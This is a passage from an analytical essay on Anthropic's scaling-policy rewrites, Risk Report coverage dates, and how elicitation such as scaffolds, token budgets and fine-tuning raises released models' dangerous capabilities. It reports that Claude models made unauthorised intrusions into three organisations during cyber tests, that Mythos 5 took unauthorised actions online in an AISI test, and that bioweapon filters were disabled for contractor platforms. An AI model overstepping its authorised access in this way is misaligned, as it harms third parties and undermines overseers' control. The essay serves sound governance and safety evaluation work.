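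Under the new wording, the baseline includes models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed risks related to chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, an analysis of any one of these risks would be enough to add a model to the baseline. Anthropic probably meant that the analysis must cover the relevant risk in each case.

### How far apart can coverage dates be?

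Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, a report covered the models on sale to the public on the day it was published. Version 3.4 introduced a coverage date, which Anthropic may place up to 30 days before publication. The report has to be complete only up to that date. Anthropic may add later information but does not guarantee that it is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists coverage dates among the changes to the policy since the previous report.

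The gap between two coverage dates is longest, at six months plus 30 days, when Anthropic sets the first coverage date 30 days before publication, publishes the next report six months later, and sets the second coverage date on the day of publication. For example, a report published on 1 January 2027 could have a coverage date of 2 December 2026. If the next report were published on 1 July with a coverage date of the same day, the gap would be 211 days. Six months can be up to 184 days, so the maximum gap is 214 days. The shortest gap is about two months, which occurs when the reports are three months apart and only the second has a coverage date 30 days before publication.

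The extra 30 days cannot accumulate from one report to the next. If Anthropic always used the full allowance, its coverage dates would be as far apart as its publication dates, which is at most six months. Over many reports, the average gap between coverage dates therefore can't be much longer than six months.

A model released on 3 December 2026, a day after the first coverage date in the example, need not appear in a Risk Report until 1 July, 210 days later. Anthropic would have to analyse it at release only if it were significantly more capable than everything the company had already analysed. Otherwise, the model could go without a Risk Report if Anthropic withdrew it before July. Such an early withdrawal is unlikely based on past practice, since the eight older models discussed above each stayed in service for about eleven months or longer.

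Under version 2.2, on the most likely reading, the latest test results could also be about seven months old before a new round ended. The old limit was similar in length to the new one, but it applied to the age of the evidence, though perhaps only for the last model Anthropic had assessed. The new one limits how long Anthropic can go before describing its models again, however old the evidence in that description is. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that a report must describe the safeguards in place "as of the coverage date", but attached no date to the evaluation results in the line above.

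### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument for the change, which had little to do with testing intervals, was that the risk to society depends on what every leading developer does. It said that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is why Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

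In its announcement, Anthropic said the old approach had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build ASL-3 safeguards, and other developers had adopted similar policies. But the capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected, government action had been slow, and some of the safeguards planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easier to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

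The ambiguity of the thresholds comes closest to explaining why the testing clause was removed. Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. They don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies, such as a laboratory trial Anthropic supported, finish after more powerful models are already available.

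Repeating the quick tests every six months with better tools would add little for a model that already passes them, but better elicitation could still change the result for an older model that failed some. Risk Reports are useful for the slow studies. If a trial finishes after its model has gone on sale, the next report is an obvious place to publish the result, and the requirement to document evaluations for each model covers it. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to include such results in any regular publication.

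Anthropic did not say why it dropped the six-month clause. A likely reason is that the clause no longer fitted the rest of the policy. Its stated purpose was to confirm that ASL-2 safeguards remained adequate, and in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels to define what future models would need. That would explain why Anthropic removed the old wording, but not why it set no new schedule for testing.

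Anthropic gave more specific reasons for publishing Risk Reports less often than system cards. It wanted the reports to be more thorough, cover more, and stay applicable for several months. It introduced the coverage date so that authors would not have to include very recent developments at short notice. Anthropic made much the same argument for the six-month interval in October 2024, and it is more convincing for a long report on many models than for a small fixed set of tests.

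### How critics have judged the rewrite

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published one of the more detailed outside analyses, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which Williams and Freund give their own views rather than the organisation's. They disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the old commitment had an escape clause. They think Risk Reports partly make up for the lost commitment, although Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress.

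Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. They do not discuss the six-month clause, but the same incentive would have applied to retesting a released model, because a bad result could trigger those requirements and a good one would change nothing. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report a worrying result with less fear of what its own policy will then require, which may make it more willing to look for one.

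They also call greater transparency, especially about internal models, a meaningful step forward. But they wrote this before version 3.1, in which Anthropic relaxed the requirement to cover those models repeatedly. The first report on an internal model may still be very informative, but readers can no longer assume that a second will follow.

The new policy also covers fewer risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with all references to cyber operations, and gave no explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these risks likely to lead to catastrophe. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of Anthropic's earlier promise to test for cyber capabilities, so a Risk Report can meet the policy's requirements without discussing cyberattacks.

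Anthropic also faces reporting deadlines from outside its own policy. According to Williams and Freund, a Risk Report's contents appear broadly consistent with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires, and with reports under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it could change the interval in the RSP without altering those duties.

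Other critics have focused on what happens after a bad result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin said he doubted the company partly because, in version 3 of the policy, it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied by citing, among other things, Anthropic's support for SB 53, its delay of the Mythos model, and its extensive reports and system cards.

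Calvin's complaint matters for reassessment because a test is more useful when its result leads to action. Version 2.2 set out a sequence of responses, from upgrading safeguards to withdrawing a released model, and version 3.0 has no equivalent. However, Anthropic still plans to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at both of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. If a new test showed that an older model with lighter safeguards had reached either threshold, Anthropic would have a clear reason to strengthen that model's protections, but the policy sets no deadline for running the test.

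## What do the published Risk Reports show about older models?

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, in February and August 2026, and has so far kept to the interval of three to six months. In both, it covers its newest and strongest models at length and most of the others briefly. Much of the February report's evidence on capabilities came from existing system cards, so Anthropic appears to have usually reassessed models already on sale by re-analysing existing evidence.

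### Dates and coverage

| | February 2026 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 February 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Coverage date | Same as publication, under version 3.0 | 15 July 2026 |
| Months since the previous report | First report | About 5½ (171 days) |
| Models analysed at length | Claude Opus 4.6; also Claude Sonnet 4 for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2", in the section on misalignment |
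| Sections on other models | 2.8, 3.8, 4.6.1 and 5.8 | 2.22, in the section on misalignment |

The second report appeared in August, ten days before the six-month limit, and the next is due by 14 February 2027. Anthropic set the August report's coverage date exactly 30 days before publication, the longest gap that version 3.4 of the policy allows. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 during that gap, so the report did not have to cover it, even though customers were already using it when the report came out.

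Anthropic's policy updates page says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Based on the release and retirement dates given earlier, at least nine models were available through its API when it published the first report. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the strongest case for re-testing in 2025, five days earlier, so it never appeared in a Risk Report as an available model.

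### Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 in the February report

In the February report, Anthropic gives each of the policy's four threats its own section, and calls the threat from misaligned AI systems "sabotage". Anthropic says in section 1.1 that it usually concentrates on one model or category and will "address other AI models near the end of the section". For automated research and novel weapons, these closing passages are sections 3.8 and 5.8. Each begins on the same page as four other subsections, so each has room for a few paragraphs at most.

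In the main sentence on re-testing, also in section 1.1, Anthropic writes that its discussion of capabilities "often draws heavily on the analyses provided in our system cards". "Often" allows for exceptions, and a report could add new results to old ones. But the sentence describes a report that starts from evidence Anthropic already has, which version 3.0 permits.

The lack of a second round of tests is hardly a weakness for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released the model earlier that month, and section 2.4 refers readers to the system card for the "pre-deployment capability evaluations". Elicitation could have changed little since then, so new tests would mostly have measured noise.

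Sonnet 4 had been on sale for nine months, and Anthropic chose it for the section on known weapons because it was the most capable model that still had only ASL-2 protections. According to the executive summary (section 1.2), Opus 4.6 has high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, while Sonnet 4 has "noticeably weaker capabilities in this domain". Anthropic rated the overall risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible.

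The comparison is probably right, but it can't show that Sonnet 4 was safe with lighter protections. Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 safeguards, so a model could be noticeably weaker and still be able to give a novice significant help with a weapon. To rule that out, Anthropic needs evidence of how far Sonnet 4 is from the threshold, and the obvious source is its testing before the May 2025 release. The summary gives no new score for Sonnet 4 and no date for its evaluations, so readers can't tell from it whether the finding reflects the tools available in February 2026 or those of the previous spring.

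Anthropic chose Sonnet 4, the right older model to discuss. The company divided its analysis of the remaining risk by level of protection, with section 4.6.1 on models under ASL-2 and section 4.6.2 on models under ASL-3. Within the ASL-2 group, a sound finding on Sonnet 4 would also cover a much weaker model such as Claude 3 Haiku. Grouping models this way is better than grouping them by age or product line, because the models in each group have similar safeguards and the strongest is the most likely to be dangerous.

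In the sabotage section, Anthropic concentrated on Opus 4.6 for different reasons. It was the most capable deployed model and the one staff used most, which gave it more opportunities to interfere with the company's work. Section 2.8 covers other models and has separate passages on two variants, a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a Claude Gov model based on Sonnet 4.5. Their shared heading refers to "alignment assessments", so these passages concern how the variants tend to behave. Even if Anthropic ran new tests for them, it would not have re-tested the dangerous capabilities of the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which it had sold since September 2025.

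### One page for the other models in August

The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and Model 2, which only Anthropic staff could use. Section 2.22, "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2", starts on page 75, and the next section starts on page 76. One page is enough to explain why the remaining models pose no more risk than those two, but too short to present new evaluations of each model, with the elicitation used and the results.

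Anthropic had planned to retire Sonnet 4 from the API on 15 June, a month before the coverage date, so the model was probably no longer available there by then. If so, the August report no longer had to cover the older model that Anthropic had given the most attention in February. Retiring a model is a good way to deal with an out-of-date test result, as far as access through the developer is concerned, and it takes less work than a new assessment. It also means that readers may learn little from two consecutive reports about how the risk from any one older model has changed.

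In both reports, Anthropic also uses older models as evidence about newer ones. In February, it supported its conclusions on Opus 4.6 with its experience of earlier models (section 2.4.1.1) and devoted an appendix to the model's "continuity with past models" (section 7.2). In August, it similarly argued that its experience with prior models made unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the models under review (section 2.9.1). If years of use have revealed no such problem in several related models, there is some reason to expect none in the next. But the argument depends on Anthropic being right about the older models, so if it later finds that one behaved worse than it thought, it should also become less confident about the newer ones.

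Anthropic also had to apply the threshold for novel weapons that it had revised in May. The old version covered models that significantly help an attacker, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This change required no new tests of Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had judged that the model could not yet give well-resourced groups any uplift on novel weapons, and a model that gives such a group no uplift can't replace its leading specialist. This re-analysis is legitimate, but it assumes that the February judgment was correct, and Anthropic had said that its rating for novel weapons was substantially uncertain.

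### Arguing from a stronger model to a weaker one

A developer with many models can save a lot of work by testing the strongest and applying the result to the rest. In a note to version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic accepts this approach for the industry in general, writing that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release.

The inference fails if the older model is better at the dangerous task itself, which can happen even when the newer model has a higher average over many tasks. Anthropic's own models provide an example. CoBench tests how well a model can do real research and development tasks from inside Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 54.8 per cent on it, and the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Yet 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) relays figures from a commentator called prinz that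 put Mythos 5 ahead on a general capability index, by 161.29 to 158.91.

| Model | General capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

Mythos Preview scored 4.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, so Mythos 5's score could not serve as an upper limit for Mythos Preview. The gap may be partly chance, and it made no difference to the threshold, since Anthropic's human researchers succeed on about 85 per cent of the same tasks. But it shows that a general index can rank two models differently from a test of the relevant skill. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index but 12.5 percentage points higher on CoBench. Anthropic described Model 2 as stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others, which is a good reason to examine both.

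Comparing older and newer models becomes harder when tests are saturated. In the August report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before about its assessment of automated research, partly because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements. A test can't rank two models that both score close to the maximum, so it can't establish that the newer one is at least as capable.

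The evaluators must also have drawn out the newer model's full ability. In the ten-step job, suppose a newer model gets each step right 92 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the January model. Without the scaffold it completes the job 43 per cent of the time, so it fails as the older model did, and an evaluator might conclude that both are safe. With the July scaffold and a perfect checker, the newer model succeeds 94 per cent of the time and the older one 90 per cent. The newer model is more capable in both cases, but because the evaluator tested it without the scaffold, they underestimated what both models can do.

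If the evaluators had used the scaffold, the newer model would have passed, and Anthropic would have had no reassuring result to extend to older models. It has had no such result for biological weapons since it released Opus 4. It could still argue from a stronger ASL-2 model to a weaker one, but the strongest ASL-2 model needed its own evidence.

A newer model can be more capable than an older one and still pose less risk if its safeguards are stronger. Suppose the newer model can complete 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, but its safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts, so an attacker succeeds in 3 per cent of cases. The older model can complete only 35 per cent of the tasks, but its safeguards stop only half of the attempts, so the attacker succeeds in 17.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's safeguards do differ. In February, it listed real-time classifiers, bug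 bounties, vetting of exempt users and controls against theft among its ASL-3 protections. For ASL-2 it listed harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities, which it called less extensive.

A rational attacker would choose whichever model helps most despite its safeguards, and that may well be an old one. A low risk rating for the newest model therefore can't be extended to older models unless they have comparable protections or are too weak to be useful. Section 4.6 of the February report is divided by protection level, which is at least the right structure for dealing with this problem.

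For misalignment, the inference is weaker still. A less capable model may be worse at carrying out a harmful plan or concealing it, but it isn't necessarily less inclined to behave badly, since that depends on how Anthropic trained it. The safest argument is probably that an older model lacks the ability or the access to do serious damage, but its access depends on current usage, which a test from the time of release can't show.

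### Updates between the reports

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis prompted by a new model, Mythos Preview, and covering only that model. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low "but higher than for previous models". This compares overall judgments and doesn't imply that Anthropic had tested the older models again. Three days later Anthropic revised the document to clarify which alignment risks it was discussing and to specify that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

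*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to publish the discussion when its policy required it. Whether this is correct depends partly on when Anthropic concluded that the model posed significantly greater risks, since the 30 days for internal models run from that date. The dispute concerns a new model, not the reassessment of an older one.

Anthropic also edited the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after release. On 25 June it corrected the description of alignment risk in the executive summary. In another revision, it updated the card to describe a safeguard on developing frontier language models, which triggers a fallback to an Opus model. These edits are not in themselves evidence of new capability tests. But the fallback gives Anthropic a practical reason to keep its assessment of that Opus model current, because switching to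 a weaker model reduces risk only if the weaker model can't do the same job with better tools.

The largest reassessment that Anthropic described in August concerned its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 vetted contractors used these platforms. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that an internal setting meant only for employees had switched off blocking and logging. The February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

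After discovering the fault, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen all the conversations from the period. The screening flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, or about one in 111,000. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Staff read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use, though it said that finding the fault made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

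This was a serious retrospective check, and it bears directly on older models because the fault began in the month when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. For eleven months, Anthropic's account of how well those safeguards covered its models was wrong for one group of users. The screening can show what these users asked for and received, but not what someone could obtain from the same models with a better scaffold, so it doesn't replace retesting their capabilities. It also depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous conversation, though as a newer model it may well do this better than the tools available at the time.

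### After the incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency named the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). The disclosure therefore provided new information about how two models Anthropic had already released might behave.

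In the report it published two weeks later, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The disclosure came after the coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic could have left the incidents for the next report, but including them was more candid.

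However, Anthropic did not base the new rating on new evaluations of the models, and it thought the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk low and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Re-analysis prompted by an event like this is a reasonable first response, since an incident is itself evidence and a company shouldn't wait for a full investigation before becoming less confident.

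The rating also applies to the threat as a whole, so it is hard to tell what Anthropic concluded about each model. The main analysis covers Mythos 5, one of the two models featured in the section. Opus 4.7 is among the "other" models, which share about a page, so section 2.22 had little room for any detailed reassessment Anthropic may have made of it.

How much reassessment the models needed depends on what caused the incidents. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from this claim, according to thezvi. Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there, and a separate case also makes that explanation look incomplete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one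 of the institute's tests, in which evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic had not finished investigating when it published the August report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, the company said it was conducting an in-depth analysis of the incidents on both occasions. A thorough analysis might recreate the test environments and run every model still on sale in them many times, with and without internet access, to measure how often each one oversteps its instructions. This would re-test the models, though more for behaviour than for the capabilities that the old six-month clause covered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), could not include such tests because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal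 report.

Mythos 5 also reviewed the August report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, asked it to judge how honest the report was, and published the result. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the model called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. A review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence that the report is reliable, but the objection about the missing incident is specific, and Anthropic was in a position to know whether it was true. Readers therefore can't assume that the public version includes every event that might have prompted Anthropic to look again at an older model.

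## How much more capable can a released model become in six months?

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show that the same weights can score far higher in hacking, mathematics and puzzle games under a better test setup. There is much less evidence about how fast such gains build up after a model's release, and the right interval between tests depends on that speed.

### What the 2023 estimates measured

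In the testing section of version 2.1, Anthropic linked to an early attempt to measure these gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). In it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They measured the score of a model trained with compute *C* after adding the technique, then estimated *C′*, the compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without it. The CEG is *C′*/*C*. Anthropic's Effective Compute expresses improvements in the same way, so a technique with a CEG of 5 equals a fivefold increase in Effective Compute on that test.

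Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and often obtained only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 20. On translation the tools made no significant difference, which corresponds to a CEG of about 1.

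In other cases they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If multiplying compute by *R* adds *D* points and a technique adds *d* points, the CEG is *R*^(*d*/*D*). For example, a better way of training the program that picks the best of many maths answers added 8 points. About 200 times more compute added 20 points, so the CEG was 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same technique would have had a CEG of about 69. They acknowledge that a high CEG can therefore mean that more training compute does little to raise scores on that test.

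| Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of question, about 1 on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times higher |
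| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. One such technique could use up most of the 2023 policy's 6x buffer. However, these figures overstate how quickly a good test goes out of date, because they mostly compare an enhanced model with one that has little or no help. If an evaluator already uses chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples, the test results already include the gains from those techniques.

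Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. Some of the large models used for comparison were undertrained for their size, which inflates the CEG. Newer models gained less from chain-of-thought prompting. Techniques probably overlap, so two that each have a CEG of 5 are unlikely to have a combined CEG of 25.

Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement over time to future research, but the maths example gives a rough indication because it compares a 2023 method with one from 2021. An eightfold gain over two years is about 2.8x a year, or 1.7x in six months. That is close to Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, but it comes from one successful technique on one benchmark.

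### Hacking tests on the same models

The clearest recent comparisons in a dangerous field concern hacking. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36. The attacker ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 36 challenges from a hacking contest for high-school students. With its basic scaffold, the model solved 58 per cent on a single attempt. The best method within the budget raised this by more than two-fifths, to at least 81 per cent.

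The attacker could not use outside expertise or a stronger model. They could let the model retry, give it more steps, have it rewrite its prompt after each failure, redesign its workflow, or fine-tune it on its successful attempts. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts also helped, but training for twice as long made the model's solutions less varied, so retrying helped less.

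Part of the improvement comes from comparing many attempts with a single attempt. The comparison is fair when an attacker can retry freely, such as when analysing a program on their own computer. It is much less fair when the target is a login page that locks after a few failures. In that case the attacker must improve the model beforehand, which usually takes more computation.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's success rate more than extra attempts do. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt success rate on a set of university hacking challenges from 2.0 to 7.7 per cent. Allowing the original model a second attempt raised its rate only to 3.0 per cent. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result is most relevant to models whose weights are stolen or openly available.

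The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a simpler change, giving models a larger budget of tokens (the word fragments they read and write). AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on two attacks in simulated networks, a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill. In AISI's narrower hacking tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks required up to 50 million.

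### When more computation helps

Larger budgets do not help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, ten times per task. The models could submit many answers. In half the runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half they learned only that it had been received. The table shows the average gain from extending the budget beyond the usual published limit.

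| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
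| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The software benchmarks already had generous limits, so there was less room for further gains. The study also included earlier AISI data on ten models attempting 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, the highest budget tested.

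Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether their answers were correct and 9.3 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer better reflects what someone without an answer key would get, and it lowered the success rate on most benchmarks.

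Applying the hacking results to biological weapons is risky because laboratory work gives much slower feedback than an attempted hack. The evidence is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where it was least clear that the six-month clause applied.

### The same puzzles with a better memory

The most dramatic comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to make room.

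The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the harnesses remains at any one setting. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the weaker harness and 98.6 per cent with the better one. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. The better harness also cost less to run at every setting.

OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's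 own tests of Astra are consistent with its findings.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. A dangerous-capability test should use the better harness. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so ordinary customers had a stronger system than the one in the official test. Like these puzzle games, a long cyberattack requires a model to remember what it has tried.

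### Gains at release and gains over time

None of these comparisons measures improvement over six months. The attacker in Wei and colleagues' study needed eight hours of computing, and ARC Prize published Astra's scores on both harnesses at the same time. Most of the gains were immediately available to anyone with the better setup. The comparisons show how much a first test can underestimate a model's ability, a problem Anthropic had already admitted on a smaller scale. Evaluators should look for such gains before release.

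A released model can become more capable over time if someone invents a technique that did not exist at the first test, or if a known technique becomes cheap enough for more people to use. If the price of running a model halves in six months, the same money buys twice as many tokens. Assuming performance rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, doubling the budget gives about 30 per cent of the benefit of a tenfold increase. Applied to the largest gain in AISI's simulated attacks, that is an improvement of about 18 per cent without any new technique.

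Older models may benefit less from new methods that depend on long runs. AISI found that larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but helped the newer ones more. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath. These findings are a reason to re-test recent, strong models first. They are less reassuring about an older model that was already close to a threshold, since it may need only a small gain to cross it.

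### Why time horizons don't give the answer

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR figures in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the time horizon for software engineering has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow 2.7x in six months. But the trend compares successive models with different weights, so it does not mean that a model released in January can do tasks 2.7 times as long by July.

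AISI's simulated company attack more cleanly separates progress between model generations from gains on fixed weights. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which is progress between generations. The gain from raising one model's budget to 100 million tokens comes without any change to its weights.

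Even a trend across new models depends on test conditions. AISI estimates models' time horizons for hacking under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it considers relatively low, and notes that recent models benefit most from higher limits. To measure how fast an old model improves, evaluators would need to rerun it on the same tasks with the best methods available at each date.

### How much could build up between tests?

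Even without a measured rate, we can calculate which intervals would be adequate under different assumptions. If better elicitation increases a released model's Effective Compute by a fixed fraction *g* every month, the total gain after *m* months is a factor of (1 + *g*)^*m*. The last column of the table considers a model that starts a factor of two below a dangerous threshold.

| Assumed gain per month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Time to reach the threshold from a factor of two below |
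|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.06x | 1.13x | 1.27x | 35 months |
| 5% | 1.16x | 1.34x | 1.80x | 14.2 months |
| 10% | 1.33x | 1.77x | 3.14x | 7.3 months |
| 20% | 1.73x | 2.99x | 8.92x | 3.8 months |
| 35% | 2.46x | 6.05x | 36.6x | 2.3 months |

At 5 per cent a month or less, even a yearly test would catch this model in time. At 10 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year, six months is just short enough, because a round that starts then and takes a month ends when the model has gained 1.95x. At 20 per cent, a round that starts after three months and takes a month finishes too late. At 35 per cent, neither a three-month nor a six-month interval works, and the developer would need stronger safeguards from the start or nearly continuous testing.

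The starting margin matters as much as the rate. A model four times below the threshold has twice as long as the table shows, while one only 1.5 times below has a little over four months at 10 per cent a month. With no fixed interval, as in version 3.0, a model that is far below the threshold or improving slowly may be safe for years, but the safety of a model close to the threshold depends on the developer noticing that the old result no longer holds.

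Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy also required a full assessment after a fourfold gain in Effective Compute. Better elicitation would have to raise a model's Effective Compute by about 26 per cent a month to reach that threshold in six months. At Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year, it would take about 15 months. By this standard, six months was a cautious interval for a released model, provided that the clock applied to that model and the estimate was roughly right.

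The calculation assumes steady growth, but an old model probably has a limit beyond which better prompts and tools add little. The 12-month column is therefore less reliable than the others, especially at high growth rates. Gains are also specific to a task, so a model could improve by 10 per cent a month in hacking while barely improving in biology.

### Is a date a good trigger?

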